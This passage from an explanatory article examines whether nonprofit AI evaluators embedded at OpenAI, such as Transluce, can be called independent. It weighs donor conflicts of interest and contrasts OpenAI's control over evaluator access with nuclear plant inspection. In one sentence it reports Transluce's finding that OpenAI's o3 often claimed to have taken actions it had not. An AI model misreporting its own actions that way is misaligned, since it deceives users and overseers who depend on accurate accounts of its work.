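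But the figures can't be used to estimate how biased AI assessments are. Drug companies may sponsor trials of treatments that are more likely to work, which would explain some of the difference. There are also far too few embedded assessments to compare paid with unpaid ones. And Transluce is funded differently from a laboratory that a drug company pays to test its product. Its money comes from donors, some of whom work at the company being assessed and more of whom work at that company's main competitor.

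It is unclear which results those donors would want. A drug company wants its drug to succeed, but someone who gives money to Transluce because they are afraid of powerful AI may be more impressed by an alarming discovery than by a clean result. That could still bias the research, but not in a way that would help OpenAI. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he might well agree that this money could encourage exaggeration.

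The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that funders differ in what they can do. A donor to Transluce can stop giving, but can't edit a report or forbid a line of research. A company that might buy Goodfire could make Goodfire's shareholders rich. Both are conflicts of interest, but they aren't equally serious. Nonprofit evaluators have also published findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed. Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work led to calls for regulation. These examples show that money from people connected with AI hasn't stopped the evaluators from criticising leading AI companies, but they don't prove that the evaluators publish everything they should, because nobody can count any findings they softened or left out.

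That reply is more convincing against the charge that the evaluators are useless than against Bak-Coleman's doubts about the word "independent". He has a good case there, since most people would hesitate to call Transluce independent once they knew who its donors were.

He also points out that the idea of embedded evaluators comes partly from the nuclear industry, where inspectors work full-time at power plants. Industry money pays for the American inspectors too, because they work for a government regulator that recovers most of its budget through compulsory fees on the companies it regulates. But a plant's owner can't choose its inspectors or shut them out after an unwelcome report. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Even if that is true, a government could hire people who have it, including staff from these four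 organisations, and give them a legal right to see what they need. At present OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends, rules on their requests for access and will decide whether to invite them back. It would have the same powers if none of Transluce's funding came from people connected to AI.
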